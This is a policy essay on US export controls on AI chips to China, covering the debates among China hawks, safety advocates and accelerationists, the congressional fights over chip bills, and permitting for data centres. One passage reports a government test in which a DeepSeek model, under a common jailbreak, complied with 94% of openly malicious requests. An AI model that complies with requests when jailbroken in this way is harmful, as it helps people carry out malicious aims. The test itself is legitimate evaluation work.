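Another objection is that chips matter less than they used to. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) points to better algorithms and model designs, which let a developer do more with the same hardware. Amodei accepts that such gains are large. He guesses that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold each year, and he thinks DeepSeek's model was roughly on that trend. But companies put the savings into a better model, at the same cost or a higher one, rather than buying fewer chips, so companies with more chips gain more from each new idea.

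Executives in China mostly agree with Amodei about this. The Center for Strategic and International Studies collects some of their remarks in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*. In July 2024, DeepSeek's chief executive said that his company's problem was the bans on advanced chips and had never been money. In May 2025, a vice-president at Tencent's cloud business called limited computing resources the most severe problem. These statements deserve some weight, because an executive who wanted the bans lifted would do better to claim that they had failed.

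If the purpose of chip controls is to govern AI, America may not need to stop Chinese companies from renting chips as well, because the owner of a data centre can watch what a customer runs and cut the customer off. Amodei told ChinaTalk that renting worried him less than sales for this reason, though he wanted large-scale renting stopped eventually. Silicon Ranch's essay *Export Controls Are AI Safety* goes further, suggesting that America could ban chip sales but give Chinese companies broad access to cloud computing, with monitoring for dangerous work. For someone who mainly wants to beat China, this would defeat the purpose, because Chinese companies could train competing models on the rented chips. Feith calls renting a loophole, and by May 2026 Anthropic did too. The government sided with them in its November 2026 rule on remote access.

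### Fewer developers at the frontier

One argument for chip controls is that they reduce risk simply by keeping the number of leading developers small. Each additional company that can build a dangerous system could be careless, and somebody has to supervise it. Silicon Ranch compares the controls to efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

Amodei also argues that a Chinese company at the frontier makes regulation harder than another American one would. Congress can bind Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI with one statute, so each can take precautions knowing that the others must do the same. No legislature can do that for American and Chinese companies together, and Amodei describes relations between the two countries as "Hobbesian international anarchy".

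Anthropic also argues that Chinese developers are less careful. Its 2026 paper reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested one of DeepSeek's models with a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests to get around a model's safeguards. The model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Both the government and Anthropic have an interest in such a finding, but the difference is too large to dismiss. Many Chinese models are also open, so users can remove any safeguards the models have.

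Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts that a large American lead is safer. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he cites Stuart Armstrong and colleagues' formal model of an AI race. In that model, when each team knows only its own capability, adding teams makes the outcome worse at low levels of capability but better at higher levels. So the model doesn't support a general rule that fewer developers are safer.

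Even if there should be few developers, someone still has to decide which ones. The Silicon Ranch essay concedes that American researchers tend to assume the answer is America and its allies, and that Chinese researchers have no reason to agree. Anthropic bases its answer on the type of government. It argues that authoritarian rulers have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that powerful AI could free them from that limit. This may well be true, but the concern, which China hawks share, is about how people would use an obedient AI. The worry about misaligned AI would apply equally to a reckless company in California.

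### The accelerationist case

China-hawk accelerationists argue that AI will largely determine economic and military power, so America should build it as fast as it can. They add that because computing power limits how fast anyone can build AI, and China has less of it, America should use chip controls to keep that advantage.

David Feith, a senior fellow at the conservative Hudson Institute, set out this position to the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026. He said America should "innovate aggressively at home" and sell freely to friendly countries, while keeping advanced chips, rented computing power and chipmaking machines out of China's reach. Feith favours light regulation at home, but export controls are among the most intrusive regulations in the industry, which raises a question of consistency. He answered that free enterprise has never required a country to sell its most sensitive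 technology to hostile powers, and that America "would not have sold rockets to the Soviet Union".

He also argued on commercial grounds that chips sold to China help Chinese companies train better models and build stronger cloud services, which then compete with American ones in the rest of the world. Maximising chip sales to China could therefore cost the American industry more than the sales earned. This argument should appeal to accelerationists who want American companies to lead, but not to those who want more AI regardless of who builds it.

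The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 likewise promised to remove regulation that slows AI companies down and called for denying advanced compute to foreign adversaries. That same month, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 to China again. Feith told the senators that the plan's export policies "haven't yet been realized".

It is hard to say how many accelerationists hold this view. Wright named none of those who opposed the H200 sale. Feith's testimony lays out the argument, but he is a China hawk who doesn't describe himself as an accelerationist, so it provides little evidence of how popular the argument is among e/acc's followers.

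The China hawks and the safety advocates work together. In January 2025 Amodei and Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, wrote *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025) for the Wall Street Journal. They told the incoming administration that it could establish "a historic advantage for the U.S. and the free world". Feith's figures for Chinese chip production come from Institute for Progress research that Saif Khan, formerly of CSET, helped to write.

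Amodei also uses both arguments. In his January 2025 essay he contrasted a bipolar world, in which China gets millions of chips, with a unipolar one, in which only America and its allies have the most powerful AI and might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. His argument there was about military power, and he didn't propose using any of the lead for safety. Days later he told ChinaTalk about the six months. The two arguments are compatible, but it is hard to tell which one his support for the policy depends on. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the policy, since it competes with Chinese developers and needs large numbers of advanced chips itself. But companies with that interest don't always support export controls. Jones (2025), in *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance*, noted that Microsoft, which also buys advanced chips and sells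 AI, was then campaigning against the Biden administration's broader limits on chip exports.

### Chinese chipmaking and the calendar

Critics of both camps say that a country cut off from foreign chips will learn to make its own. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that scarcity has pushed Chinese engineers to write software that uses computing power more efficiently, so the controls may be speeding up the progress they were meant to slow.

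Feith replied that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries, electric cars and drones without any comparable American controls. He argued that Beijing wanted self-sufficiency anyway, so selling it chips would only help it reach that goal. Anthropic says China's big state programmes for chipmaking began years before the controls, and it cites an analysis that puts Huawei's output of computing power at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

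The examples show that China can build an industry while it still has access to foreign supply, but they don't rule out that losing access would add to its efforts. Better evidence for Feith is that Beijing blocked imports of the H20 and delayed the H200 after Washington had agreed to sell them. A government that turns away foreign chips to protect its own chipmakers would probably keep supporting them if the controls ended.

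Amodei concedes that China will probably catch up in chipmaking over 10 to 15 years, but he calls this "almost irrelevant" because he thinks the critical period for AI will come by 2030 at the latest. In January 2025 he expected AI smarter than almost everyone in 2026 or 2027, and by May 2026 his company was writing about 2028. Ding objects to the assumption that the critical period will come so soon. He has studied how earlier general-purpose technologies spread, and he found that electricity took decades to change armies, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. He argues that if AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, the benefits of the controls shrink and the independent Chinese chip industry they encourage becomes a bigger problem.

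Much of the dispute about chipmaking is thus about timing. Recent events better support Amodei's view of the speed of technical progress. Anthropic reports that with its Mythos Preview model, Firefox fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. But that is the company's account of its own product, and finding browser bugs is very different from reorganising an army, so Ding could still be right about how fast the effects will spread.

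The dates matter less to Feith, who wants a "durable strategy". A lead that lasts only until 2035 or 2040 isn't enough for him, which is one reason he thinks controls on chipmaking machines may matter more than controls on chips. A safety advocate who expects the dangerous period to be short, though, can accept China catching up afterwards.

### Whether controls help or harm a treaty

Many safety advocates think the United States and China will eventually have to agree on limits to AI. Supporters of controls argue that China won't accept a pause unless the alternative is a race it is losing, and that it would have little reason to stop if it had as many chips as America. In their view, lifting the controls before negotiations begin would give up leverage America needs to get an agreement. Anthropic likewise claims that talks on safety are most likely to be productive when America has a large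 lead, although it writes about influencing Chinese practice, not about a pause.

Amodei expects little from negotiations. He told ChinaTalk that the existing arguments about danger were nowhere near strong enough to persuade two competing superpowers to give up the technology, and that people who want a pause should first look for better evidence. Without it, he thought agreements might make the world 10% safer, which he considered worthwhile.

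*alesziegler's quick takes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues the opposite, that chip controls make an AI agreement between America and China harder to reach. It assumes that neither country will accept permanent inferiority in AI. China's leaders remember a century in which technologically superior powers humiliated their country, and they have watched it catch up in one industry after another. They would probably sign only an agreement that set the same ceiling for both sides. To reach it, America would have to wait for China to catch up or give up some of its own capabilities. The larger the American lead, the more America would have to give up, and the harder it would be to win support for the deal in Washington. The controls also antagonise Chinese leaders and make them less willing to trust an American proposal.

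The argument that a wide lead gives America leverage is incomplete because it considers only what China wants. Such a lead may make China more willing to stop, but it probably makes America less willing.

alesziegler also suggests that the Cold War's nuclear treaties came only after the Soviet Union had more or less caught up. That is true of the agreements that limited the size of the arsenals, which began in 1972. But in 1963 the two countries and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons above ground, when America still had several times as many warheads. The history suggests that unequal rivals can agree to restrict an activity, and that equal limits on capability are harder to reach before parity. A ban on certain dangerous kinds of AI training might be more like the test ban than the arsenal limits, in which case the American lead would be a smaller obstacle than alesziegler fears.

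There is some evidence that controls make talks harder. When Amodei called for a slowdown and chip restrictions in the same essay, the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described it as an attempt to curb China's AI development "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", according to Romero. A state newspaper might have attacked any American proposal, but this one was easy to attack. Ding worries in particular about verification. A treaty might rely on devices built into chips to show what each side is computing, and China may be less willing to accept them after America has spent years using chips against it.

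The researcher Zilan Qian has argued that Americans shouldn't call export controls "AI safety", because the label damages safety work with Chinese colleagues. The Silicon Ranch essay, a reply to her, grants that the controls hamper engagement somewhat, but notes that different organisations handle controls and engagement, and that some exchanges on safety frameworks have succeeded while the controls were in force. Amodei's understanding is that an earlier American delegation found little interest in AI safety on the Chinese side. It remains unclear how much harm the controls do, because they were introduced while relations between the two countries were getting worse for many other reasons.

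In Nonzero, Wright proposes that America relax the controls to the extent that China helps build a framework for international cooperation on AI. This takes the argument that the controls give America leverage more seriously than most of its supporters do, since leverage is only useful to someone prepared to give it up. Wright says "things get fuzzy" when he asks keen supporters of the controls how America should use its advantage. One difficulty with his plan is that China could leave the framework at any time and keep the chips it had received. Rented computing power would be a better offer than chips, since America could withdraw it if the cooperation stopped.

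China hawks have little reason to accept looser chip controls in exchange for Chinese promises on AI safety. In 2025, after Beijing threatened to retaliate, the administration shelved a rule that would have extended restrictions to companies at least half owned by a blacklisted firm. Feith told the Senate that this had reopened a basic way around the controls. He would presumably see a trade for safety promises as another such concession.

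Anthropic's position is less clear. Its 2026 paper mentions using leverage to encourage Beijing to cooperate on AI governance, but all its recommendations on China's access to chips and models would tighten restrictions, and it includes nothing America might offer in return. In a second essay on pacing, in December 2026, Amodei backed the three chip bills in the defence package and called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might reach powerful AI first. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also supports the bills, but he wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country and company joined. Mowshowitz presumes Amodei would still oppose a full pause. If that is right, Amodei would use part of the American lead to proceed more cautiously but wouldn't give it up in exchange for a treaty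 to stop, which puts him closer to Feith on this question than to the safety advocates who want such a treaty.

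## The accelerationists who fought chip controls

In early 2025 hardly anyone in American business argued publicly for selling China advanced chips. When the White House asked for advice on its AI Action Plan that March, no major technology company suggested it, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025). By December the president had agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and David Sacks at the White House were the leading advocates of this change. They persuaded Trump but had much less success in Congress.

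### Huang, Sacks and the race

Huang had a commercial reason to object. When the government stopped H20 sales to China in April 2025, Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge, mostly for stock it could no longer sell there. The next month Huang called the controls "a failure", as Dyos (2025) reported in *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips*. He then persuaded Trump in person to allow the sales again, arguing that America was better off if China depended on American chips than if it had none.

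Sacks led the officials who sided with Huang. His position is harder to explain, because he also says that America is in a race it must win. In *The AI Race With China Is a Lie*, Woodhouse points out that Sacks has said China is only three to six months behind and warned that regulation could erase America's lead. Yet Sacks would let Nvidia sell China everything except its newest generation of chips. If a few months of regulatory delay could make America lose the race, he should also worry about giving China a large supply of extra chips.

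Huang avoids this problem because he doesn't seem to believe in the race. In 2025 he told CNN that he didn't think it ultimately mattered who got there first. Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed Huang's April 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, and concluded that Huang still doesn't take AGI seriously and thinks of Nvidia as an ordinary computer hardware business, only larger. Huang counts as an accelerationist because he wants more AI and objects to most limits on it, but he doesn't share Yudkowsky and Andreessen's belief that AI will decide humanity's future.

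Amodei said at Davos in January 2026 that selling AI chips to China was a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Huang called the comparison "lunacy", according to NDTV's *Jensen Huang Slams Dario Amodei's 'Nukes To North Korea' AI Chip Analogy*. The comparison matters for export policy because someone who thinks of chips as weapons rather than ordinary products will want a strong reason to sell them, not a strong reason to give up a customer.

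### Dependence on American chips

The first argument for selling chips to China is that it keeps the country dependent on American technology. AI developers write much of their software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and moving it to another company's chips takes work. As long as Chinese companies can buy Nvidia chips, their engineers will probably keep using CUDA. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said on CNBC in the summer of 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack", meaning the chips, software and models that work together.

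Chinese officials were so angry about Lutnick's use of the word "addicted" that they told developers to avoid the H20 and use domestic chips or older hardware, according to Phenomenal World. The ban on buying Nvidia chips followed within weeks. Lutnick's wording wasn't the only obstacle. By May 2026, none of the H200s and similar AMD chips that the Commerce Department had approved had shipped, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Selling chips to China can't make it dependent on America if the Chinese government won't let companies buy them.

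Beijing's reaction does suggest that it thought the dependence would be real. Many Chinese developers already depend on American chips that they rent. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that rented chips in overseas data centres supply two-fifths of China's AI computing power. America can cut off rented chips but not sold ones, so dependence is a better argument for renting chips to China than for selling them.

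### Huawei and the chips China can make

Huang's second argument is that bans help Nvidia's Chinese competitors, above all Huawei. He said in Taipei that export controls had given local companies "the spirit, the energy, and the government support" to develop faster. By his account, Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market fell from 95% to 50% after Joe Biden took office.

The fall in market share is weak evidence that Huawei has caught up. The US government had barred Nvidia from selling its best chips in China, so Nvidia would have lost share even if Chinese chips hadn't improved. It would be more useful to know whether an Nvidia chip sold in China replaces a Huawei chip or adds to the total. If it replaces one, the sale takes revenue from Huawei and gives China little extra computing power. If it adds to the total, the sale helps Chinese AI developers and does little harm to Huawei,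 which can still sell everything it makes.

For now, most sales would probably add to China's total computing power, because Chinese factories make so few advanced chips. The forecasts that Feith and Anthropic cite put Chinese output at a few per cent of American output or less. Huang told Patel that China already has abundant computing power of the kind that Anthropic used to train Mythos, its most powerful model at the time. But he also said that giving up the Chinese market would badly hurt the American technology industry. Mowshowitz objects that Huang is inconsistent, because he claims that sales make no difference to China's computing power but decide whether its developers stay on CUDA. Huang's argument is stronger in the longer term, since customers who switch to Huawei today help pay for its later chips.

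Phenomenal World uses DeepSeek to argue that the controls can't work. Either the controls kept American chips from DeepSeek, which then built a strong model without them, or DeepSeek got the chips anyway. But DeepSeek may have bought many of its American chips legally, before the government restricted them, which Amodei thinks is a large part of the explanation. In that case, its success shows mainly that the early rules were too loose.

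### Market share as a measure of winning

Sacks and Huang also argue that the country whose technology the world uses leads in AI. This is a reasonable argument about most countries. Anton Leicht writes about AI politics and would like safety advocates to make peace with the "tech right" around Sacks. He credits the administration's pursuit of market share with letting middle-sized countries buy the best AI and with denying China those markets.

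China differs from other customers because it is also the United States' rival. Feith accepts the argument about market share for allies and partners but still wants to deny China the chips. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, took a middle position in September 2025, saying the government should control the most advanced chips but American companies shouldn't miss their chance to spread their technology around the world.

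Huang told Patel that AI is a "five-layer cake" in which chips are one layer and models another, and that export controls sacrifice his layer to help the companies that make models. Mowshowitz replies that who has the computing power and the best models matters much more than who made the chips. By Huang's measure, America would be winning even if the world's best model were Chinese, as long as it ran on Nvidia chips.

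Mowshowitz also points out that Nvidia can't make enough chips to meet demand, so each chip it sells to China is one an American company can't buy. The administration's January 2026 rule partly addresses this by requiring exporters to serve American customers first. Nvidia had just spent months fighting a bill based on the same principle.

### The GAIN AI Act and the "doomer" label

Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, proposed the GAIN AI Act in 2025 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. It would have required companies to offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Members of both parties supported it. Banks defended it on Steve Bannon's podcast *War Room* as an "America First" measure, and said he didn't know how anybody could be against it.

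Nvidia, which might have made as much as $50 billion from AI chip sales to China over the following year, opposed the bill. Huang told reporters at the Capitol that it was "detrimental" to the United States. Nvidia also argued in Washington that the bill was the work of "doomers" and a product of left-wing paranoia. This surprised the bill's Republican supporters, some of whom had probably never heard of the quarrel between doomers and accelerationists.

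The label described this bill poorly, though it had some basis, since people with ties to the safety movement had argued for chip controls years earlier. Banks, a conservative, said he wanted to keep American chips from America's enemies. His bill would also have helped American companies get more chips, which should appeal to accelerationists but not to people who want AI development to slow down everywhere.

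Sacks made a broader version of the accusation at about the same time. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that in November 2025 he blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that effective altruist billionaires had funded with $1 billion. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder he had in mind, replied that technology had greatly improved human life and that leaders of both parties shared its concern about the risks. The funding is real, but it isn't needed to explain most of the distrust. A student who writes about effective altruism told Roytburg that most people who distrust AI worry about cheating, bias or losing their jobs.

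Leicht argues that Sacks attacks safety advocates, even though other critics of AI are more hostile to technology, because it is politically safe. There are "no effective altruists in the GOP", he writes, whereas speaking the same way about people who worry about jobs or children's mental health would put Sacks in conflict with powerful Republicans. Nvidia may have reasoned similarly. By blaming doomers, it could attack a Republican senator's bill without arguing that Republicans were wrong to worry about China.

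The campaign succeeded, and Congress left the GAIN AI Act out of the final defence bill at the end of 2025. The label probably wasn't the main reason. Eastland reports that the White House backed Nvidia's lobbying, and Banks later said the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists. Leicht argues that by then Nvidia was so important to the economy and the stock market, and Huang so close to the country's political leaders, that the company no longer needed Sacks to make its case to the president.

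### The 42 to 2 vote

Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, responded to the H200 decision with the AI Overwatch Act. The version the committee considered in January 2026 required a licence for chips above one performance level and banned sales to China of chips above a higher level. Congress could block a licence by passing a joint resolution. According to MS NOW, the bill would also have revoked existing licences and stopped sales until the administration submitted a national security strategy for AI exports.

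Mast compared this to the way Congress reviews foreign arms sales. He said Huang could sell as many chips as he liked for video games, but these chips were about "the future of military warfare". Congress could block a licence by joint resolution, but the president could veto it, so Congress would probably need two-thirds of both chambers to stop a sale he wanted.

Sacks publicly opposed the bill, sharing a post on X with the comment "Correct". According to the post, the bill would handicap Trump's strategy towards China, and "Never Trumpers" and former Obama and Biden staff were orchestrating it. Mast replied that Sacks was free to advise the president to sell H200s, but that he himself would advise against it. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, alleged that people were being paid to criticise the bill online.

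The committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*. Republicans Andy Barr and Rich McCormick voted against it without explaining why at the meeting. Darrell Issa, a California Republican, voted present. He complained that the bill would make Congress a regulator, a role he said it isn't good at, and that a review at the end of the licensing process could delay production.

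The vote was a clear defeat for Sacks, but the committee was less united than it appeared. Gregory Meeks, its senior Democrat, wanted a direct ban on H200 sales and accepted Mast's bill as a way to delay them. Republicans were willing to give Congress more power over Trump's chip policy, but when another Democrat proposed adding a statement that selling H200s to China endangered national security, the committee rejected it on party lines.

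In Roll Call's account, members argued about China's military and the powers of Congress, and nobody mentioned losing control of AI. Most who voted against Sacks seem to have been ordinary China hawks, or Democrats glad to oppose Trump on China. Elizabeth Warren, the Massachusetts Democrat who became the Senate's most prominent critic of Nvidia, gave another reason in September 2026, saying that technology billionaires shouldn't be able to bargain away export controls for their own profit. An accelerationist or a safety advocate could share or ignore that complaint about corporate power.

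### What changed by December 2026

The industry's position hardened after the vote. In September 2026 the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, asked congressional leaders to keep a chip-tracking bill out of the defence package. In a version of the market-share argument, the council said foreign customers would stop trusting American products if they thought Washington controlled those products. According to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026), groups representing the major AI companies were lobbying hard against the export bills, with Anthropic the notable exception.

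By then Senate Republicans had agreed to include the bills in their version of the defence package. A scandal then broke over Megaspeed, a company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips. Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, and Hakeem Jeffries, who expects to become House speaker in January, promised to work for the chip provisions.

Banks and Warren, now joint sponsors of the AI Overwatch Act in the Senate, used the scandal to demand its passage. The administration didn't endorse the bills but no longer opposed them outright. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the White House added the provisions against remote access to chips abroad. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still thought the existing limits on older chips were enough, and said on 20 November that "the proper chip restrictions are in place", according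 to the Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026).

Huang changed his tone more than his position. He told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that until recently he "did not see clearly enough" Nvidia's place in geopolitics, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). He also conceded that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, but blamed companies several steps removed from Nvidia's own customers, CBS News reported in *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony today*. The day before, ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) had described him as standing firm on sales to China.

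When Huang told the senators that the most advanced chips should go to American companies, Banks asked why he had fought the GAIN AI Act. Huang said he didn't know the details of that bill and didn't recall calling it detrimental.

By the time negotiators cleared the export bills for the defence package, the AI Overwatch Act had become more acceptable to Sacks's side. Lau and colleagues described the November draft as a permanent ban on selling China the most advanced chips, but the version Eastland later described is temporary and exempts the H200. That is close to what Sacks had wanted on direct sales, though he and Huang lost more on remote access and tracking.

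### Andreessen Horowitz on chips and models

Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that Marc Andreessen co-founded, is a powerful opponent of AI regulation, but its own statements don't show that it opposed chip controls. In March 2025 the firm summarised its advice to the White House in *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan*, by Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025). It asked for federal rather than state regulation of AI models, rules against harmful uses instead of rules about development, computing resources for startups, and support for open models. The firm wrote a good deal about beating China in the summary but did not mention selling it chips.

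On a16z's podcast *The Little Tech Agenda for AI* that autumn, Collin McCune, the firm's head of government affairs, was asked directly about China and export controls. He said the firm had spent most of its time on the regulation of models and their uses, and much less on export controls. He noted that many people thought Biden's Diffusion Rule was too restrictive, but did not quite say he agreed.

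McCune was much clearer about controls on models. A ban on exporting an open model could in practice be a ban on publishing it, and he worried that Congress or the states might ban publication by accident. But he supported the idea of limiting American investment in Chinese companies, and he said it was very important to keep powerful American technology away from China's military.

He ended with an argument that sounds like Huang's: the more America locks down its products, the more foreign markets Chinese companies will take. But he had just been talking about open models, and he didn't apply the point to chip sales in China. A firm with these views could support or oppose selling the H200 there. Its investments don't show which side it would take either, because American AI startups need scarce chips and don't obviously benefit when Nvidia sells chips to China.

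### Who profits from the policy

Nvidia's potential revenue from China has been much larger than its actual revenue there. Some analysts thought H200 sales in China could bring in as much as $30 billion in a year, but in the second quarter of 2026 those sales made up less than 1% of the company's data-centre revenue. Nvidia's sales of less advanced chips to China come to a little under $10 billion a year, based on the quarter that ended in October.

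Nvidia fought hard to sell to China, even though it could sell every chip it made elsewhere, partly because it depends on a few very large customers. Five big cloud companies provide about 60% of its revenue, and two of them, Google and Amazon, make their own AI chips. ChinaTalk attributes Nvidia's interest in China and in smaller Asian cloud companies partly to its fear of relying on so few buyers.

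Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it gains from chip controls. The controls do it little harm because it trains and runs Claude mainly on chips from Google and Amazon. Huang told Patel that Anthropic was responsible for all the growth in sales of those rival chips, and he blamed himself for not investing in the company early enough to win its business. Nvidia has since invested in Anthropic, so it would share in any profit Anthropic makes from weaker Chinese competition. The investment doesn't seem to have changed either company's position. Nvidia still earns its money mainly by selling chips and dislikes the controls, and Anthropic still supports them.

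OpenAI and Google compete with the same Chinese companies as Anthropic, but both belong to the trade association that lobbied against the chip-tracking bill. This suggests that protection from those competitors isn't enough to explain Anthropic's support for the export bills, and is some evidence that Anthropic believes its own arguments. The evidence isn't strong, because the association also represents Nvidia and AMD, and OpenAI depends on Nvidia for most of its chips. Mowshowitz's motives are easier to judge because he owns Nvidia shares, which he disclosed before arguing that the company shouldn't be allowed to sell its chips to China.

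## Faster permits and more power for data centres

Accelerationists disagree about selling chips to China, but they broadly agree that America should build data centres faster. Some safety advocates agree too. Their position is harder to explain than support for chip controls, which slow some AI developers down, because faster permits for large data centres could bring AGI closer.

### Why it takes years to power a large data centre

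Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025), a report on how the government could speed up construction, forecasts that a single training run will need a 2-gigawatt data centre in 2027 and a 5-gigawatt one in 2028. At full load, a 5-gigawatt site would use about 44 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, as much as about four million average American households. It would also be more than five times as big as the largest AI data centre operating in September 2026, which had a capacity of about 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI. In early 2025, the Institute for Progress (IFP) estimated that a 5-gigawatt cluster would be about 50 times the size of the largest then running.

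Companies care much more about how long they wait for electricity than about its price. By IFP's figures, buying one Nvidia H100 chip and building the data centre around it cost about $45,000, or $11,250 a year over a four-year life, while a year's electricity for the chip cost about $550. Doubling the price of power would add about 5% to the annual cost, but a company that already had the chips and waited six months for a grid connection would lose an eighth of their working life.

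Part of the wait comes from the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), a 1970 law that requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions before making them. It covers a data centre or power plant that uses federal land or money. Other laws limit pollution, but NEPA doesn't, so under NEPA an agency can approve a project even if it expects serious damage. Agencies can skip the study for types of project with small effects by declaring a "categorical exclusion", as they do for nearly all federal highway projects. Large projects usually need a full environmental impact statement, which can take years.

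Opponents can then sue, and until December 2026 they generally had six years to do so. The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours building more energy projects, reviewed appeals court decisions from 2013 to 2022. It found that NEPA lawsuits delayed energy projects by 3.9 years on average, although agencies won 71% of the cases, according to The Western Journal's *Green New Deal Lovers Beware*. The review covered only cases that reached an appeals court, so the average probably overstates the delay from a typical lawsuit. But the risk of a long case can deter lenders even when nobody sues.

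A data centre on private land may avoid NEPA review but still need zoning approval from the state, county or city. Anthropic says these approvals can take several years and are among the most common reasons energy projects fail. The federal government has little power to speed them up, so most plans for faster construction use federal land. A project there avoids local zoning but needs NEPA review, which federal officials can speed up.

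The grid causes the longest delays. A new power plant typically waits four to six years to connect while the utility works through a queue of applications, tests whether the grid can handle the plant, and adds any equipment the tests show is needed. New transmission lines have taken more than ten years on average since 2005, partly because state regulators have to approve them. The United States built 55 miles of high-voltage line in 2023, compared with an average of 1,700 miles a year from 2010 to 2014.

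A company can avoid some of this by generating its own electricity on site. But even the largest American nuclear plants produce only 4 to 4.5 gigawatts. Gas is quicker, since a developer can build an efficient plant in about three years if it can get the turbines. In early 2025 GE Vernova, the largest manufacturer, had reportedly sold all it could make until after 2030. American makers of transformers and circuit breakers were taking about three years to deliver. Changes to environmental law don't relieve these shortages, so faster permits may help less than their supporters hope.

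### Five plans from 2025

Five proposals from the first seven months of 2025 show that the camps largely agreed on construction but agreed little on its terms. President Biden signed an executive order on AI infrastructure in January, in his last week in office. IFP proposed Special Compute Zones soon afterwards. In March, Ramaswamy and colleagues published Andreessen Horowitz's advice to the White House. In July, Anthropic published its report and President Trump issued an executive order.

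| Plan | What it would speed up | What it asks in return | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden order, January | Leases of federal land for AI data centres | New clean power to match consumption, security standards | American leadership, security and clean energy |
| IFP, early 2025 | Permits, finance and scarce equipment for clusters of at least 5 gigawatts | Protection against state-backed hackers | Keeping the most powerful AI in America and out of thieves' hands |
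| Ramaswamy and colleagues, March | Startups' access to computing power and data | Nothing | Competition from startups, and staying ahead of China |
| Anthropic, July | Environmental reviews, power lines and grid connections | Developers pay for their own power lines | National security and economic growth |
| Trump order, July | Environmental reviews and use of federal land for large projects | No security or clean-power conditions | American leadership in AI |

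Biden's order offered developers sites on Defense and Energy Department land. Besides the conditions on security and clean power, it called for companies that used the sites to work with the government on testing their models for national security risks. It was the only one of the five plans that addressed what the models could do. Trump's order revoked it six months later. The new order covered data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, along with the gas turbines, power lines and other equipment that serve them, and directed agencies to write more categorical exclusions.

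IFP thought Biden had asked for too much clean energy and too little security. It argued that gas would have to supply much of the power in the next few years, and that his order did nothing about the shortage of turbines. Under IFP's own plan, companies could build very large clusters on federal land, at coal plants that were closing, or wherever construction was likely to be quick. The government would help finance new nuclear and geothermal plants. It would also give data centres priority for turbines and transformers under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president put defence needs first.

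In return, companies would have to protect their models against the best state-backed hackers. They would meet existing government security standards, screen their staff, and let government teams attack their systems to look for weaknesses. IFP argues that AI companies spend too little on security because any company that spends heavily while its rivals don't will fall behind in building better models. It says that spending more would make business sense if it got companies power sooner.

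Parts of the plan should trouble safety advocates. IFP suggests that agencies could classify some environmental reviews, which would leave opponents without the details they need to sue. It also suggests that the Defense Production Act might let the government skip reviews or override local zoning, though it concedes that projects under the act have so far had to go through NEPA. Secrecy makes sense for a site's security arrangements, but classifying reviews would also make it harder for anyone outside the government to find out what a company was building.

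Anthropic wanted to speed up most of the same steps. It asked for a general environmental review of AI data centres before anyone had chosen a site, so that agencies could reuse the findings, and for federal approval of power lines in place of state approval. As a last resort, it wanted the president to consider using the Defense Production Act to make utilities connect sites that were critical for national security. A large data centre takes up to two years to build, so a site would need its approvals by 2026 to open in 2028.

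Anthropic proposed no security or safety conditions for AI developers, though it did suggest cybersecurity rules for imported grid equipment. So the company best known for its concern about safety asked for less in return for faster permits than a think tank whose main cause is economic and technological progress. Anthropic had a commercial reason, since it would have had to meet any conditions itself. It also treated safety rules as a separate matter, and in the same month published a proposal to make the largest developers disclose how they manage serious risks. Separating the two proposals makes each easier to pass, but it also lets a government adopt the faster permits and ignore the safety rules, which is roughly what Trump's order did.

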